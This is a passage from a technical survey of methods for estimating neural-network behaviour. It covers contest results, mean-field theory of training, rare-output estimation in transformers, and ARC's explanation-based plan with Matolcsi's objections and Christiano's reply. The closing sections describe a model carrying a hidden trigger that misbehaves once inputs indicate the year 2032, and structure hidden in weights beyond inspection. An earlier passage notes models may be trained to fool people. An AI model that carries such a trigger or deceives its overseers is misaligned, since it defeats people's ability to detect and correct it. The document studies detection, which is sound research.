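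Final results will come after Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026, when AIcrowd will rank each team's chosen program on new networks. Most of the public results so far come from contestants' own reports. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, a Phase 1 entry, adjusts its samples so that their low-order moments equal the known ones. Its score improved 23-fold during development and finished 2.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference with the same amount of compute. Its developers concluded that they had been wrong to spend most of their effort on an analytic estimator, which they had believed was winning because they misread a table in the contest's software.

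That result goes against ARC's expectation, but it comes from a depth where ARC's own theory predicts trouble. The published reports are also a poor sample of the entries. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a contestant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of which had no description. Prizes for the best score give teams a reason to keep their methods secret. Under ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the separate prize for the best algorithmic idea favours mechanistic methods, so its winner need not resemble the top-ranked programs.

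*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an early Phase 2 report, combines a form of covariance propagation with improved sampling, weighted 0.75 and 0.25. It reports an error about 25% below its baseline on 100 public networks, using 9% of the budget. We would expect a reduction of this size if the two methods' errors are unrelated and sampling has three times the squared error of covariance propagation. In that case 0.75 and 0.25 are the best weights, and the mixture's squared error is 25% below that of covariance propagation alone.

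## Trained networks, whose weights are not random

Methods for random networks assume that the weights are independent of one another and of the data. Training breaks this independence because it adjusts every weight in response to the same errors.

A simple linear network shows the effect. It has one input and n hidden neurons. Neuron i multiplies the input by w_i, and the output is the input times the average of a_i·w_i over the neurons. All the a's and w's start as independent standard Gaussians, so for an input of 1 a wide network's output starts near 0. Suppose we train it to output 1 for that input, using gradient descent in very small steps. Each a_i changes in proportion to the error times w_i, and each w_i in proportion to the error times a_i. When the output reaches 1, the correlation between a_i and w_i across the neurons is 0.71. If we still assumed they were independent, we would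 predict an output of 0.

Trained neurons keep a different kind of independence, because they affect one another only through the error they all share. Let τ be the error added up over the training time. For every neuron, training multiplies a_i + w_i by e^τ and a_i − w_i by e^(−τ), so the other neurons influence it only through τ. Averaging over the starting values gives an output of sinh(2τ), which reaches 1 at τ ≈ 0.44.

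### Physics calculations that follow training

Dynamical mean-field theory applies the same idea to deep networks. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan, 2022) works it out for wide networks that learn by gradient descent. The equations follow from a cavity argument in which one neuron is removed, the rest of the network trains without it, and the neuron is then put back. Its initial weights are independent of everything the other neurons did, so the signals it receives over the whole training run are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance is a kernel, a table that compares the previous layer's outputs for every pair of training examples at every pair of times. A second kernel does the same for the gradients that arrive from the layer above.

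Two corrections complete the description. The first accounts for how the weights have changed since the start of training, and it accumulates past errors, like τ in the small network. The second accounts for the neuron's effect on how its neighbours trained, part of which feeds back to the neuron. Bordelon and Pehlevan obtain the second correction by averaging over the initial weights. Because the backward pass reuses the weights of the forward pass, the average contains a term for each pass and a term that couples them. The coupling term is the counterpart of the Onsager term in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model.

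The kernels are themselves averages over neurons, so the solution must be self-consistent. One guesses the kernels, draws many sample neurons from them, recomputes the kernels from the samples, and repeats, much as in population dynamics.

One shortcut for the full calculation is to keep the kernels at their initial values. In the small network, when this shortcut predicts that 13.5% of the error is left, the true figure is 9.3%, because the weights grow and speed up learning. Another shortcut is the gradient independence assumption from the previous section. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that each shortcut can break down where the self-consistent solution still matches simulated networks. They also trained convolutional networks of several widths on small images, and the loss and kernels followed nearly the same course at each width. This is weaker evidence because it shows that a wide limit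 describes these networks but doesn't test the solved equations on them.

The theory requires the width to go to infinity while the depth, the number of training examples and the training time stay fixed. It also requires random initial weights and, as in the small network, an output scaling that makes the weights of a wide network move enough to matter. It needs no assumption about the data, because the kernels are computed from the actual training inputs, but this takes a lot of computation. Each kernel has 10^8 entries with 100 examples and 100 time steps, and would have 2.5 × 10^13 with 50,000 images and the same number of time steps.

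### Learning from a random teacher

Another group of physicists chose a more realistic width but a less realistic source of data. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies a student network that learns from examples labelled by a teacher, a random network of the same shape. The teacher is in effect a planted solution. Both networks have two layers, with a hidden layer proportional in size to the input instead of infinitely wide. The number of examples is comparable to the number of weights.

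They predict that a student with little data learns only certain combinations of the teacher's weights. To see how this can happen, suppose the teacher has two hidden neurons, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and outputs the sum of the squares of their inputs, x₁² + x₂². A student with weights (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) computes the same function, up to rounding, so the two sets of weights can't be distinguished with any amount of data. If the networks use cubes instead of squares, their outputs differ. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the teacher gives 1 and the student gives 0.71.

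A general activation function contains both kinds of term. With 100 inputs, an arbitrary quadratic function has 5,050 coefficients, so about 10,000 examples can determine it. An arbitrary cubic function has 171,700, far too many for 10,000 examples to determine. The student can learn the cubic part only by finding the teacher's individual neurons, which have just 5,000 weights if there are 50 of them. Barbier and colleagues call this alignment specialization. They predict that it occurs only with enough data, and that practical training algorithms may fail to find the specialized solution even then.

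This complicates comparing the theory with simulations. A run that starts from the teacher's weights can test whether the specialized solution exists, while a run from random weights tests whether training reaches it. Their results can differ without refuting the theory, as in the planted colouring problem.

*Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) assumes that the inputs are independent random draws, that the teacher's weights are drawn independently from a known distribution, and that the student has the teacher's architecture. The student is Bayesian, meaning that it averages over all weights in proportion to their probability given the data (the posterior distribution). If the student's assumptions exactly match how the teacher was generated, the teacher is statistically equivalent to another draw from the posterior.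 In problems matched in this way, the overlap between two draws has one typical value and replica symmetry does not break, but it can break when the student is mismatched.

Internet text does not come from a random two-layer network, and gradient descent does not draw weights in proportion to their probability. In the perceptron, algorithms found rare, dense regions of solutions that the calculation for typical solutions did not capture. The teacher-student results therefore show that cavity-style calculations can describe learned structure if a theorist specifies that structure in advance.

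### Rare outputs of a language model

Nobody can specify the structure of a language model in advance, but one can still presume independence and measure the error. Wu and Hilton (2024) did this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using small transformers of one, two and four layers. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. The task was to estimate how often a model gives its highest score to a chosen token (a word or piece of a word) when the input is random.

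The inputs came from eight distributions, such as random English words or random hexadecimal characters, with each token drawn independently. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure the true probabilities. They chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,536 times. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would usually produce no examples of the target, so its estimate is no better than a constant.

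Their method based on independence is quadratic logit decomposition, or QLD:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the 512 numbers (the activation) from which it computes its final scores.
2. Rescale the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest vector that makes the target token win.
4. Split each activation into a part a along that vector and a remainder b.
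5. Combine every a with every b, and return the fraction of combinations in which the target wins.

The last step tests 4.3 billion artificial activations, the same number as the samples used to compute the true probabilities. For each b, the values of a that make the target win form an interval, so the program can sort the a's and look up how many lie inside it.

The gain depends on how much each of the activation's two parts, a and b, contributes to the outcome. If a and b are Gaussian and contribute equally, an event of probability p takes about 1/√p samples to detect instead of 1/p. For a one-in-a-billion event, that is about 32,000 samples. If a alone decides the outcome, there is no gain. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) says that the method grew out of an attempt to model the scores as Gaussian. The Gaussian fitted the bulk of the data but not the tails, and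 splitting the activation turned out to be the useful part.

The rescaling in step 2 makes a and b uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. Suppose a and b are each +10 on 0.5% of inputs, −10 on another 0.5% and near 0 otherwise, and the target wins only when both are +10. QLD multiplies 0.005 by 0.005 and estimates a probability of 0.000025. The true probability is 0 if a and b are never large on the same input, and 0.0025, a hundred times the estimate, if they are always large together with independent signs, although a and b are uncorrelated in both cases.

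### How the independent split compared

Wu and Hilton compared QLD with two forms of importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target more likely and then reweights the results. An input that is 1,000 times more likely under the new distribution counts for a thousandth as much. One version raises the probability of input tokens that increase the target's score, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can take account of combinations of tokens.

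They scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives average losses over the eight distributions.

| Layers | Best constant | Gaussian fit | QLD | Importance sampling by token | Importance sampling by random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
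| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

QLD beat the constant and the Gaussian fit but did worse than both forms of importance sampling. Its advantage over the constant fell from 32% with one layer to 18% with four. More samples helped only up to a point, and QLD was still worse than importance sampling when it stopped improving. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption is what limits it.

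These figures depend on a correction. Many raw estimates were exactly 0, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) score the uncorrected estimates with a loss that stays finite at 0. Importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided this but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

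Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that reaches the rare event through a series of easier ones, without recombining activations. It keeps the activations that come closest to making the target win, generates new ones at least that close, and repeats. If each stage kept half, 30 stages would reach a probability of about one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better because most of its errors were overestimates.

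The new method generates activations from a fitted distribution that still treats the rescaled coordinates as independent, though with heavier tails than a Gaussian. In tuning runs, the Gaussian version typically had about five times the loss. Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates on the hexadecimal inputs to the fitted distribution. The ground-truth estimates are noisy too, since a probability of one in a billion is estimated from about four observed cases.

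QLD presumes independence only once, at the last layer, and ignores how the earlier layers compute the activation, so these experiments don't show how well the presumption could do if it used the structure of the network. Hilton says he hopes for methods that also use the intermediate layers. Estimation can also work where searching for inputs fails. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives the hash's probability immediately.

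There is one favourable result for a trained network, though the network is tiny. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, studies a recurrent network trained on an algorithmic task. A slight change in the weights almost never changes the network's answer on any sampled input, so gradient descent cannot optimise measured accuracy directly. A deductive estimate of accuracy over the whole input distribution does change smoothly with the weights, and training on that estimate raised accuracy beyond what the standard loss achieved.

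### Learned structure as advice

ARC proposes to stop treating a trained network as a random one. In June 2026, Michael Winer of ARC described the plan as turning worst-case problems into average-case ones. The weights may be very unusual among Gaussian draws but typical of some other distribution. Given a description of that distribution, the estimator can again presume independence for whatever the description leaves open.

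The planted formulas illustrate the idea. A random 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables and 6,000 clauses takes about 182,000 bits to write down. If somebody built it around a hidden solution, 1,000 bits are enough to describe that solution. Given those bits, the clauses are again independent random draws. In ARC's terms, the 1,000 bits are advice.

Because the advice has to be found, the Alignment Research Center has a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. In this version, a second algorithm tracks the training run and builds the explanation alongside it, in about the same computing time as training. The estimator then has to match sampling on average over the random seeds used in training.

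The explanation may have to include facts that nobody could check from the finished network. Suppose training consists of generating a million random networks and keeping the one whose true average output exceeds the estimate by the most. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, this network's error is nearly five times the usual size, although its weights show no pattern. An algorithm that tracked the selection can supply the estimator with this information, but the estimator has to use it without checking it.

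ARC's most developed attempt concerns a network with one very wide hidden layer and only its output weights trained. Cumulant propagation should fail here, because training can make high-order cumulants large. For example, training could make the weighted sum of the hidden neurons approximate x₁x₂x₃x₄ for independent Gaussian inputs. This product has mean 0 and variance 1, but its fourth power averages 81, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. ARC instead approximates the sum by a polynomial in the inputs, supplies the coefficients as advice, and then has to add up an infinite series built from them. In 2025 ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was still looking for an efficient method otherwise.

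Winer says the general problem is far from solved. ARC has no standard way to encode structure and no complete account of what an estimator should do with it. He writes that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's reply

David Matolcsi worked on this research at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed it would succeed. He puts the chance that the full plan works at about 0%, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

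One of his doubts is about the conjecture that every surprising mathematical fact has a reasonably short explanation. A possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square matrix of that size with entries ±1 and mutually perpendicular rows. Mathematicians expect it to be true, but ARC looked for a simple heuristic argument for it and found none.

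Matolcsi's main objection is that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because that is what follows in the training text. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it can also take as given that "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", it would miss the deception that ARC wants to detect. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts can be taken as given.

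He also worried about how to use a limited budget for explanation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A search that rewards good explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the facts that matter for safety. Restricting the search to what the model "understands" would require a definition of understanding, which ARC did not have.

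Paul Christiano, whose 2022 paper with Neyman and Xu started this line of work, replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. ARC once expected to accept some logical facts as unexplained, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now intends to explain everything that follows from computation alone. An estimator should then be able to predict how much losing its queen hurts a chess program, and do so more accurately than one could by playing the games. Only facts about the outside world, such as which words follow "Barack", would come from data.

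Christiano thinks this plan removes the budget problem for computation. A network with a trillion parameters gets one explanation of about that length, which should help with any typical question about the network. The explanation leaves out details with no structure, and the estimator handles them by calculating for longer.

Christiano answers the objection about good behaviour by arguing that "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact about text, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. A method biased toward simple facts about the data would therefore not include the second claim. He acknowledges that choosing which facts about the world to model is still an allocation problem, and that ARC has not focused on it.

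Winer adds a reason for learning about the data from samples but not about the model. Training has optimized the model's parameters, unlike the world, to look good to people and possibly to fool them. For example, suppose a model fails when its input exceeds 3, and the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean that is in fact 0. Counting failures in 10,000 samples finds about 13, so the estimated failure rate is typically off by 27%. Using the samples to estimate the mean, and then calculating the failure rate from it, reduces the error to about 3%. This improvement depends on the Gaussian shape being right, and for the scores in Wu and Hilton's models, the Gaussian fit was hardly better than a constant.

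Christiano's reply makes the plan easier to test, but it gives no example of the plan working. The plan is easier to test because failure on purely computational tasks could no longer be blamed on unexplained facts about the world. Matolcsi had said he would be impressed by a single method that explained several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and Winer's admission implies that ARC does not yet have one.

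The disagreement matters most when a network contains a hidden trigger. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until its input indicates that the year is 2032. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different detail of the input, and the model misbehaves when all three fire. Multiplying their firing rates on test documents with randomly filled-in details gives a tiny but non-zero probability of misbehavior, which reveals the danger without anyone having to write a convincing document from 2032. On real documents from 2032, all three details would be right at once, so the model would misbehave. The estimate is useful only if someone has found the three neurons and knows that they act together, and finding them is the hard part.

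That search may be hopeless if it begins with the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If structure could be hidden in a network's weights in the same way, no analysis of the finished network would reveal it. Winer gives this as ARC's reason for recording structure while training creates it. That plan requires observing training from the start, and Matolcsi pointed out that a company might only be refining a base model it had trained earlier. He understood ARC's view to be that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.
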